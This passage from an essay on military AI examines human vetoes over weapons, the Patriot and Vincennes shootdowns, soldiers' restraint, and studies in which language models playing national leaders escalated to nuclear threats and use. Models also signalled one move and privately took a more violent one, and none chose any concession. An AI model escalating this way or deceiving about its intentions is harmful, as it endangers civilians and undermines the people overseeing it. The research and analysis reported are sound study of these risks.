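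This reply exposes a gap in Lacey's plan. He wants officers who understand war more deeply than any staff before them, but machines would fight the battles in which officers used to learn, so he has to rely on schools and simulations to train them. The reply is weaker against the argument from speed. Even a gifted commander's glance takes seconds, and experience can also mislead, since people are quick to see patterns they have seen before. James Johnson argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) that wider use of AI makes human involvement in strategic judgement more important. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Reimagining Command and Control* (2024) likewise calls command the essential human task in war and lists empathy and morality among the qualities it draws on. Both may be right about what a commander should contribute, but she can contribute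 it only if she can change what happens.

### Approval before action and command by negation

A person in the loop has a veto because the system needs their approval before it acts. Command by negation, a U.S. Navy term, resembles supervision on the loop, except that the commander supervises people. Subordinates act within their area and keep her informed, and their actions stand unless she objects, which saves a great deal of time when a fleet is under attack. Some weapons offer a choice of modes. Patriot, the U.S. Army's air-defence missile, has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2017).

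If an officer is distracted for one decision in twenty, requiring approval for each attack delays one attack in twenty, while letting attacks proceed unless vetoed allows one in twenty to go ahead unreviewed. Which is worse depends on the target. Failing to fire at an incoming missile can be disastrous, whereas an attack on a suspected arms depot can usually wait. In 1991 a software fault kept a Patriot battery from intercepting a Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans, as The Register (2004) recounts from a U.S. government audit.

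The difference disappears once an officer approves everything out of habit, and Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that AI encourages such overreliance, known as automation bias. To be worth anything, either kind of veto needs:

- Time to examine the target.
- Independent information, from a source other than the one the machine used.
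- Competence, including knowledge of the mistakes this particular system tends to make.
- Authority to refuse without first persuading a superior.
- No penalty for refusing. If holding fire can end an officer's career and hitting the wrong target cannot, she will learn to approve.

People sometimes overrule a machine under great pressure. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes how Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, decided in 1983 not to report an apparent American missile launch to his superiors because he believed, correctly, that the computer was wrong. But an army that approves hundreds of targets can't rely on everyone who reviews them to act as Petrov did.

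### How many errors get through

Suppose a system nominates N targets, a share e of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share d of the wrong ones. The number of wrong targets that pass is:

N × e × (1 − d)

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 target nominations are wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors. The other 50 wrong targets pass. One officer who spent 20 seconds on each nomination would finish all 1,000 in 5.6 hours. At 20 minutes each, she would need 333 hours, or about two weeks of work day and night.

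Forty-two officers could do 333 hours of review in one eight-hour shift, so the total is a weaker argument for letting the machine decide than it seems. Keating reports that American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, and a force that can do that can probably find 42 reviewers. The number of targets therefore doesn't rule out careful review of those that a staff picks in advance. But adding reviewers doesn't help when a missile is a minute away, because it doesn't give any of them more time to decide.

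Better software does not guarantee fewer mistakes either. If the error rate falls to 0.05 but the officers are so impressed that they stop checking, d falls to zero and 50 wrong targets still pass. A high d can also mislead, because an officer who tossed a coin over each nomination would catch about half of the errors but also reject about 450 of the 900 good targets.

Which errors a reviewer can catch depends above all on the information she has. Suppose that 90 of the 100 wrong targets come from an outdated database, which, for example, still lists a school as the barracks it used to be. The other ten are the program's own errors, such as labelling a bus as a military truck. A reviewer who looks up the school in the same database will find a barracks and approve the strike, so she can catch only the program's errors. If she catches half of those, d is 0.05 and 95 wrong targets pass. If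 she spends 20 minutes on each nomination and catches all ten, 90 still pass.

If s is the share of errors that come from data the machine and the reviewer both rely on, and c is the share of the other errors that she catches, then the share of all errors she catches is d = (1 − s) × c. As s approaches 1, d approaches zero, however careful she is. A recent photograph of the building, or a call to someone who knows the town, would help more than the extra 327 hours of reading. Keating writes that outdated data probably led to the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

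Stale data at least began as somebody's observation. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* describes a worse case, in which a system's own outputs come back to it as evidence. For instance, one program might mark a suspected depot on Monday, and another might count that mark as confirmation on Thursday. A reviewer would then see two reports that agree, although nobody had looked at the place.

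### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when an American Patriot missile destroyed it and killed both crew members. The Patriot computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, explains how this could happen. The computer's criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the threat from Iraq, so they were broad enough to include a descending jet. The Tornado should also have answered the battery's electronic query with a friendly code, but the equipment for doing so had a fault the crew did not know about.

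The battery's soldiers launched the missile themselves, so there was a human in the loop. They had the authority to hold fire but lacked almost everything else on the list. The inquiry estimated that they had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, puts the time at less than ten seconds. Either way, they had little time to investigate, though according to the British account, waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

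They had little independent information, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They reached headquarters through a radio relay at another battery and could not see the wider picture of what was flying. Their training had covered generic threats but not how to recognise a false alarm. Hawley adds that earlier tests had shown the software misclassifying aircraft, but that the crews' training never covered this. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) conceded that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of their skills for tracking other aircraft had "atrophied". Brittain-Hale and Soldaat fear this kind of skill loss, which happened here with software far simpler than today's.

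The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the inquiry's summary mentions no threat to punish them for holding fire. Eleven days later, another Patriot unit shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that Patriot units had engaged nine Iraqi missiles in a sky that saw some 41,000 coalition flights. With so many friendly flights and so few missiles, even a very small error rate can make friendly aircraft a large share of the targets. Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, but by Hawley's count U.S. Patriot units fired on only eleven targets in the war, so 18 per cent of their targets were friendly. A crew that knew this would have had good reason to doubt any alarm that nobody else could confirm.

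The same report contains the best evidence for automation in this case. Eight of the nine engagements of Iraqi missiles succeeded, and the other probably did. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system, but it objected to using that design among thousands of friendly aircraft and recommended giving operators more control. That proved difficult. When the Army later tested new Patriot software and a new command post, Hawley found that mistaken shots at friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too common, partly because the soldiers' training had not improved enough. He warns against putting much of the blame on the 2003 crews, who did what designers, trainers and commanders had prepared them to do.

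### USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, with some 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner accurately. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which drew on the ship's data tapes, Aegis recorded an aircraft climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor and sending a civilian code, but the crew believed that an F-14 fighter was diving at them.

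The mistake developed over seven minutes. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airport that it shared with military jets. One operator's equipment briefly picked up a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The code may have come from another aircraft on the ground, because he had left the equipment trained on the airfield, but he announced an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody pursued this. In the last minute or so, another crew member began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. Navy medical officers thought this might be "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are sure of what is happening misperceive whatever doesn't fit.

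The captain, Will Rogers, turned the firing key himself, so formally this was approval before action. But General George Crist, who headed U.S. Central Command, wrote that Rogers practised "command by negation" and therefore depended heavily on his air-defence adviser, whose reports stood unless someone questioned them. The adviser, who said he "had no reason to doubt" the men who told him the aircraft was descending, repeated their claim without looking at the display in front of him.

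Rogers used his veto once. His adviser wanted to fire at 20 miles, and he refused because the ship had detected none of the electronic signals he would expect from an attacking fighter. That independent information gave the airliner another minute or two. Once it was within ten miles, he had less than a minute left, most of his attention was on the gunboats, and everything he heard about the aircraft came from people who had already decided what it was.

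A superior on another ship could have provided a second check. Rogers told the task force commander that an F-14 was approaching and asked him to agree to an attack. The commander agreed, provided that the Vincennes warned the aircraft first. But he was relying on the Vincennes's own identification of the aircraft, so his approval had the same weakness as that of a reviewer who consults the machine's own database. His operations office had airline schedules, but nobody had plotted them in the room where his staff followed the fight.

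Rogers also had more to fear from waiting than from firing. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in 1987, the Navy told captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first and had an unambiguous duty to protect their ships. Crist gave the adviser a mild letter of censure for not checking his information, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn.

Supporters of automation can fairly cite the Vincennes, because the computer had the altitude right and frightened people got it wrong. But Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, as Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in the US Department of Defense report. The airliner came from a military airfield, flew straight at the ship and ignored repeated warnings, so a program with rules based on those facts might also have fired. Crowe doubted that the false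 report of a descent was decisive, while Crist thought it may have been pivotal.

The Vincennes and the Patriot battery both fired in self-defence against attacks that were not happening. Lacey would let machines act without human approval in self-defence, where speed matters most but errors are also hardest to catch. The large screens that Captain Rogers was watching could not show altitude in real time. As a modest remedy, Crowe suggested that they show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Rogers would then have had the correct information without asking anyone.

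## What is known about empathy and restraint in human soldiers

People who fear that machines would take mercy out of war assume that mercy now prevents a good deal of killing. Walzer's cases of naked soldiers show that it prevents some. Measuring how much would require counting the people whom soldiers could have killed but chose to spare, and armies don't record decisions not to shoot. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from claims about how often soldiers shoot, surveys of how they treat civilians, laboratory experiments, and a few cases in which the people involved later explained their actions.

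### Marshall's claim that most riflemen did not fire

The best-known figure comes from S. L. A. Marshall, an American journalist who worked as an Army historian in the Second World War. According to American Heritage, he claimed in his 1947 book *Men Against Fire* that no more than a fifth of the infantrymen in any American unit in combat, and usually about 15 per cent, had ever fired at the enemy. If that were true, and the others held back because they did not want to kill, restraint would be normal among soldiers, and a machine that always fired would be far deadlier than the men it replaced.

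Marshall said the figure came from group interviews, in which he asked enlisted men after a fight what each had seen and done, then pieced the battle together from their answers. Chambers (2003), in *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, interviewed Frank Brennan, a former lieutenant who escorted Marshall to two or three such sessions in Korea in 1953. About half a dozen men would sit in a bunker for an hour or two while Marshall asked open questions and made an occasional note. Brennan thought this worked very well for reconstructing a fight. But the question of who had fired came up only incidentally, and the captain who had accompanied Marshall in Europe could not recall him ever asking about it.

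Marshall claimed to have filled some 800 notebooks, but historians have found only a few, and his papers contain no statistical analysis. He also said he had won a battlefield commission in the First World War, but he had been a sergeant building roads behind the lines and became an officer months after the armistice. Chambers concludes that the firing figure was "probably a guess". Marshall still has defenders. The historian Kelly Jordan accepts his later claim that more than half of American infantrymen fired in Korea, but attributes this to smaller squads and more automatic weapons, while Marshall's admirers attribute it to the training his book inspired.

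Even a careful count of soldiers who didn't fire wouldn't show how many held back out of mercy. A rifleman may hold fire because he can't see anyone, because a shot would give away his position, or because he is too frightened to lift his head. Brennan's platoon in Korea "fired pretty consistently after they were told to" and came back from patrols needing more ammunition. Marshall may have been right that many soldiers don't shoot, but he left no good evidence of how many, or that pity was the reason.

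### What American troops in Iraq reported

The U.S. Army has better data on the opposite problem, soldiers who mistreat people they have no reason to harm. Its fourth Mental Health Advisory Team, known as MHAT IV, surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq between August and October 2006, according to Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*. It was the first of these teams to include questions about ethics. Human Rights First, an advocacy group in New York, listed the shares who agreed with some of the statements:

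| Statement | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| All non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Torture is acceptable to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Torture is acceptable to get information about insurgents | 36% | 39% |
| I would risk my own safety to help a non-combatant in danger | 25% | 24% |
| I would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 55% | 40% |

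About 10 per cent of the troops said they had mistreated non-combatants, which meant unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone or damaging property. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives somewhat different figures for the soldiers in the same survey: 13 per cent had damaged property, 6 per cent had hit or kicked someone, and only 44 per cent would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. The percentages are therefore best treated as rough.

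Fewer than half of the soldiers in a U.S. Defense Department mental health assessment endorsed dignity and respect for all non-combatants, yet only about one in ten admitted to mistreating someone or damaging property. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* overstated this restraint when she said that the troops who had hostile thoughts did not act on them, but she had a point that attitudes and conduct can differ. Many soldiers probably behave decently because of rules, supervision and habit, whether or not they feel much empathy for the people they encounter.

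A survey like this can't reveal the true rate of abuse. The answers were anonymous, but the units' own mental-health staff handed out the questionnaires (Cooper, Newton and Yarvis, *Provision of Mental Health Services in Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07*), and some soldiers may have kept quiet. The words "when it was not necessary" also left each soldier to judge his own case, so a man who thought a kick was justified could honestly leave it out. The questions that Warner and colleagues list cover insults, property, blows and the rules of engagement, but not whether a soldier ever held his fire out of pity. Arkin has used the survey to support his case for robots, but he would also need to know how often soldiers show such restraint.

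### Hugh Thompson at My Lai

In the My Lai massacre of 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed between 347 and 504 unarmed Vietnamese, according to the Zinn Education Project's *March 16, 1968*. Hugh Thompson was flying a reconnaissance helicopter over the area, where intelligence reports had placed Viet Cong fighters. But nobody shot at him, and with each pass he became surer that something was badly wrong.

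PBH Network's *Meet Hugh Thompson, The Hero Who Stopped The Mỹ Lai Massacre* reports that Thompson landed his helicopter beside a ditch that held about 150 people, many of them dead, and told a sergeant that these were civilians who needed help. The sergeant waited until Thompson left, then fired into the ditch. Thompson landed again when he saw soldiers advancing on a bunker where villagers were hiding. He told his crew that these people were going to die and that he wasn't going to let it happen. According to Americans Who Tell the Truth's *Hugh Thompson*, he blocked the soldiers with his helicopter, had his crew aim their machine guns at them, and got the villagers out. Later his crew chief, Glenn Andreotta, waded into the ditch and rescued a boy who was unhurt but covered in other people's blood.

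Thompson's words to his crew sound like affective empathy, and it is hard to believe he felt nothing, but duty also required him to act. Unlike the naked soldiers, who were lawful targets that someone chose to spare, the people in the bunker were civilians whom nobody had any right to shoot. Thompson later called the killing "premeditated murder". He was enforcing the minimum that the law of war demands, as someone who felt no pity but took the law seriously should also have done. The case therefore supports keeping people who can refuse and intervene, but it isn't an example of mercy beyond what the rules require.

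It is also a case in which empathy failed in nearly everyone else. The killers stood close enough to see that their victims were women, children and old men. According to Digital History's *Summary of Peers Report*, which covers the Army's inquiry, part of a platoon fired on houses in the nearby settlement of My Khe from the outskirts for about five minutes, killing mostly women and children, and then went in and carried on. Thompson wasn't a member of the infantry units on the ground, and from the air he could see what they were doing as a whole. An appeal to the sergeant's conscience had achieved nothing, but the threat of machine guns worked. Many fellow officers shunned Thompson for years as a turncoat.

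People on both sides of the argument about machines can cite My Lai. A robot with Arkin's ethical governor would not have shot the people in the ditch, but if a robot lacked the governor, a helicopter crew could not have stopped it by aiming guns at it.

### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Arguments for keeping people in charge of weapons often cite Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of an American missile attack was false, alongside Thompson, but Petrov's reasons were quite different. On the night of 26 September the early-warning computer reported one launch and then four more, and rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". Petrov telephoned headquarters to report that the system had malfunctioned. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had triggered the satellite's false alert.

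A film about Petrov has him say that he didn't want to be responsible for a nuclear war. He denied having had time for such thoughts in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015): "I had to decide how reliable the information sent by the computer was." He doubted it for several reasons. Ground radar, which he trusted more than the satellites, had not confirmed a launch. He also found the alert suspiciously strong, because it had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks and he wasn't sure that was possible, he told the BBC (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013). The alert also showed only five missiles, and he told The Washington Post that people who start a war don't start it with so few, in an interview quoted in a document at the National Security Archive.

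That last thought is cognitive empathy. Petrov worked out what an American president who wanted a nuclear war would do, and saw that the attack on his screen didn't match. He could reach that conclusion without feeling anything for Americans, and engineers could build part of that reasoning into a machine, for example by programming it to treat an attack as doubtful if it is too small to make sense or if a second type of sensor has not detected the launch. But somebody has to think of the check beforehand. Under Soviet procedure, Petrov was supposed to rely on the computer's output, and he departed from it.

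He also put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50. He couldn't have decided from the data alone, so something else must have influenced him, perhaps caution about an error that nobody could undo. He thought his training mattered too, because he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education. He believed that any of his colleagues, whom the military had taught to obey orders, would have passed the alarm up the chain of command. If he was right, the restraint that night depended more on who was on duty than on human nature.

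How much depended on him is uncertain. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general and expert on nuclear forces, told the same reporters that the Soviet leadership would have waited for radar confirmation before striking back. But the BBC describes retaliation as almost certain if he had reported an attack.

### A mistake by a commander who cared

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes the opposite outcome. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of U.S. Army Rangers in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight that would last 27. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers saw enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

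Ramos felt for the men on that ridge, but empathy can't protect people when the person deciding is wrong about who they are. His sources agreed, but they may not have been independent, because men who have just heard that the enemy is closing in are likely to mistake any movement for the enemy. The crew of the Vincennes made a similar error in an air-conditioned control room.

He argues from this experience that AI should inform decisions to kill in close ground combat but never make them. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers tell which by reading intent and context, and he thinks software can't do that. His own story is weak evidence for this view because human judgement failed, and he accepts that a system that flagged contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome. The story is better evidence on responsibility, because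 he told his commander immediately that the decision had been his, and nobody had to investigate a program to find out who had made it.

### Distance, screens and the decision to kill

If empathy depends on seeing the victim, people should kill more readily from far away. Experimenters can't test this on human victims, so the psychologist Abraham Rutchick and colleagues used ladybirds, which most people like. As Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* reports, they showed 317 students a machine that appeared to grind up insects (no ladybirds died). Each student received ten ladybirds in plastic capsules and had to kill at least two. Some sat two feet from the machine. Others worked from another room and saw and heard it over a video link. The experimenters told half of this group that the machine was in the same building and half that it was across the country.

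Students in the same room as the insects killed fewer of them than students using a video link. Among those using the link, the supposed distance made no significant difference. The researchers call this lack of presence "psychological remoteness". Insects are a poor stand-in for people, and students in a laboratory have no enemy, no military orders and no friends killed in the fighting.

The experiment also can't separate the effects of distance and delegation, because every student chose how many ladybirds to kill. To test delegation, researchers would need another group who switched on a program that chose the number for them, some beside the machine and others far away. If people who delegated allowed more deaths than those who chose for themselves, even at two feet, delegation would matter apart from distance. If they allowed more only from far away, a better view might be enough to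 restore restraint.

Making the decision personally does not always restrain people. Macmillan's *Does Killing Beget Killing?* summarises another insect-killing experiment, in which participants who began by killing five bugs went on to kill even more, apparently to justify what they had already done, which a machine would have no need to do. People can also feel distant from someone who is physically close. The blog Isegoria lists several kinds of emotional distance that make killing easier, including cultural distance, a belief in one's own moral superiority, and the mechanical distance of a screen or gunsight. The soldiers at My Lai saw the villagers directly, but may have felt a great cultural distance from them.

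Drone crews are far from the battlefield but still decide whether to strike, often after watching the target for a long time. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review of the research, cites a large study by Nelson and colleagues in which 8.2 per cent of U.S. Army drone operators developed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) within 24 months. Warner and colleagues found that 10 per cent of the soldiers they surveyed in an infantry brigade in Iraq met the screening criteria for PTSD. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the first is for new cases over two years and the second is for positive screens on one day. The review also reports moral injury among drone crews, which is distress from doing or witnessing something that violates one's own moral beliefs.

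Other crews seem to cope well. For *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016) gave five questionnaires to 41 Israeli drone operators, 78 per cent of whom had watched battlefield scenes. Their average scores for depression and anxiety were significantly below the cut-offs for a diagnosis. The sample was small, and some operators may not have wanted to admit a problem to researchers who worked for the Israeli military.

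These studies measured symptoms, not decisions, so they don't show that the distress makes anyone hold fire. Distress can also come too late to prevent a killing. Ethics and Armed Forces (2025) retells the story of Nik, an American Marine who felt for a 12-year-old Afghan boy but shot and killed him because the boy was firing at Nik and his comrades. Nik had done nothing wrong in law or tactics, but he can't get over it.

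### Anger, fear and loyalty

According to Harben, troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as those with low levels. Troops who had seen heavy combat and those who screened positive for a mental-health problem were also nearly twice as likely to do so. When Warner and colleagues later took combat into account, PTSD no longer predicted mistreatment, but each additional point on a 45-point scale of combat experiences raised the odds by about 7 per cent. By that estimate, ten more points would nearly double the odds. In *Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War*, Wilk, Bliese and colleagues (2013) likewise found that unethical conduct was much more strongly associated with aggression (a standardised coefficient of 0.30) than with PTSD (0.04), with witnessing atrocities (0.14) and fighting (0.13) in between.

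Opportunity may explain some of this, because soldiers who spend more time outside their bases meet both more enemies and more civilians. But the pattern also fits the sometimes uncontrollable rage that many veterans describe after the death of a close comrade. This rage comes from affection for the comrade. In the MHAT IV survey, slightly more troops accepted torture to save a comrade than to gain information, and only a quarter would have risked their own safety for a non-combatant. Soldiers feel a great deal of empathy, but much of it is for each other, and it can make them crueller to everyone else.

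Fear stops pity faster than anger does, because a frightened soldier may fire before finding out who is there. Brennan recalled that in Korea a noise beyond the barbed wire was enough to make his men fire.

Loyalty also keeps witnesses quiet, though not all of them. Before any special training, 34 of the 397 soldiers Warner and colleagues surveyed had seen a comrade mistreat a non-combatant, and 20 said they had stopped one from doing so. People exaggerate their good deeds, but if even half of those 20 answers were true, smaller interventions like Thompson's are fairly common where abuse happens.

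Leaders can strengthen soldiers' restraint. An American division in Iraq had its officers and sergeants lead discussions of 60 to 90 minutes about film scenes, including the village scenes in *Platoon*. In one brigade surveyed before the discussions and three months after, the share of surveyed soldiers who reported damaging property needlessly fell from 14 to 5 per cent, and the share who would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person rose from 42 to 64 per cent. Reports of hitting and kicking fell from 6 to 3 per cent, which could have been chance. There was no untrained comparison group, and soldiers may have given the answers they knew their sergeants expected. Still, the soldiers had seen somewhat more combat by the second survey, which should have made their conduct worse.

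On this evidence, empathy does restrain soldiers, but only weakly, and those under fire or grieving for a friend can't be counted on to feel it for strangers. It seems strongest in people who are safe for the moment, can see the person they might kill, and stand a little apart from the group doing the killing. The amount of mercy an army would lose by using machines therefore probably depends on which soldiers they replace. It might lose very little by replacing a frightened rifleman who shoots at noises, but could lose more by replacing a drone crew that has watched its target for days.

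## Language models in simulated wars and nuclear crises

Whether replacing soldiers with machines would make an army less merciful also depends on how the machines behave. Researchers study this by placing language models in simulated wars and recording their choices, since they can't test the models in a real war. In most of these experiments, the model plays a national leader in a nuclear crisis, so the results are only indirect evidence about tactical command.

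### How researchers build a simulated war

Several later studies borrow a design that Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published in 2024. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, describe its parts:

- Roles: one language model plays eight invented countries, each with its own history and goals.
- Moves: every country picks from a menu of 27 actions, which runs from peace talks to a nuclear strike.
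- Turns: the game lasts 14 simulated days. After each day a language model writes up the consequences, and every country reads them before it moves again.
- Scoring: each action carries points for escalation, from −2 for a step such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

Rivera's team tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and ran each game ten times because the models' answers vary. All five escalated early, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained to give answers that people rate highly, escalated most. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues found similar results in 12 newer models in 2025.

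Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study as finding that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their answers shifted when the scenario changed. Most later experiments have no human players, so it is hard to tell whether a person would also have escalated where a model did.

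### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had more nuclear weapons and the other had a bigger army, loosely like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

In each turn, the model first assessed the situation, then forecast its opponent's next move, and finally gave a public signal of what it would do and chose a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides chose at the same time, so neither could react until the next turn. Payne measured bluffing by comparing signals with actions. Claude's signal matched its action in 84 per cent of low-level moves, but at higher levels it usually did something more violent than it had announced. Gemini's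 signals matched its actions only half the time.

The menu described 30 options in words. Payne also gave each one a value, hidden from the models, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two values, and a lead of five points won the game.

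Each model played 14 games, counting its game against itself twice, once for each side. The table shows the share of those games in which the model reached each level.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or above) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear use (450 or above) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic strikes (850 or above) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
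| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Nuclear signalling means words and gestures, such as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, while nuclear use means firing one at a target. Press reports confused the two, which was easy to do because Payne's scale ranks a threat to destroy cities (850) above a strike on a military target (450). The table's second row therefore includes models that threatened cities without firing anything. Payne writes that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of games, but he counts anything at 450 or above as use, so the share of games in which a weapon exploded may be lower.

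King's College London, where Payne teaches, announced that the models had threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* follows Payne's own wording and gives 95 per cent as the share of matches in which the weapons were used, 20 of 21. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* put use at about 75 per cent.

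Tom's Hardware also wrote that the models launched strategic strikes three times, but they chose to do so only once. The other two strikes came from a rule that Payne added to imitate misunderstood orders and technical failures. Whenever a model acted at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing the action with one that was one to three steps more extreme. Only the side whose action was replaced knew that it was an accident. In one game GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, and in another it chose a campaign of tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Both times the program turned the choice into all-out war. GPT-5.2's own choices were therefore within three steps of all-out war, but it never chose to destroy cities.

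Gemini made the one deliberate choice, on the fourth turn of a scenario about an expected enemy first strike. Gemini is a model that follows instructions, and its briefing more or less told it to launch by stating that whoever struck first would probably survive and that "success requires decisive nuclear action".

### What deadlines do

GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when games had a deadline. In games without one, it lost all four of its matches against the other models, and its most escalatory action in a typical game was to move tactical nuclear weapons forward. In games that ended on a fixed turn, it won six of eight and typically went as far as threatening cities. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. In several games, GPT-5.2's earlier restraint had led its opponents to predict more of it, and they were still doing so at the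 deadline.

Payne suspects that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 reluctant to use violence, but that the prospect of certain defeat can overcome this reluctance. The result for GPT-4-Base in Rivera's experiment fits that idea, though nobody outside OpenAI can check it. Payne also acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the stories that came with them. In one story, the side that held more territory on turn 15 would win an entire mineral concession. In another, defeat meant the end of the regime, and the briefing said that "all options must be considered".

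A simpler experiment comes closer to separating them. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), two players choose each round between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. A player scores highest by attacking a peaceful opponent, next highest when both stay peaceful, and lowest by doing nothing while being attacked. Four models played 80 games under each set of rules. When they didn't know how long the game would last, 65 per cent of games ended in war. When they knew it would last exactly ten rounds, every game did. Letting the players message each other when the length was unknown cut the figure to 42.5 per cent.

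Game theorists would have predicted the result of the ten-round game. In the last round, the players have no future cooperation to protect, so each does better by attacking. Both can foresee this, so neither has a reason for restraint in the ninth round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Models trained on a lot of game theory may simply be applying it.

Whatever the cause, the effect of time pressure on a model's advice matters in tactical command, where nearly every order has a deadline. A model that gives cautious advice in a test without a time limit might advise a commander quite differently under a deadline, so a useful test would have to include one.

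### Eight concessions that no model made

The menu included eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. In about 650 decisions, no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to send its forces back to their starting positions, which happened 45 times. Payne finds the lack of concessions "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have taught the models how to escalate but not how to give in, or that they may treat any concession as fatal to their reputation.

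The rules of the game may offer a simpler explanation. The more escalatory side gains ground, so a concession would normally lose some, and the models were also told in their briefings that backing down would drive away allies or invite new challenges. Leaders in a real crisis make concessions to get something in return, above all the survival of their own people. Payne's game tracked territory and military strength, and neither measure included civilian deaths. A human player who cared only about winning might never have conceded either.

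### The dispute over what the games measure

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, object to calling experiments with language models wargames. They argue that a wargame is a way to study how people judge under pressure, and that the discussion afterwards matters as much as the moves. They call replacing the people with language models a "category error" because it produces data about language models and little evidence of how human leaders would behave.

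They also think the escalation was predictable. Models are trained on published text, and the classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve. Much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or live with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on being believed. Officials voice their doubts in private meetings that the training data doesn't cover.

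The category error is a serious mistake for anyone who wants to predict a president, but it matters less to an army that wants to know what its software might recommend. Panda and Reddie accept that the games can teach something about the models themselves. Their explanation for the escalation, that the models learned it from respected books, would not make it harmless, because a staff officer would still be getting bad advice.

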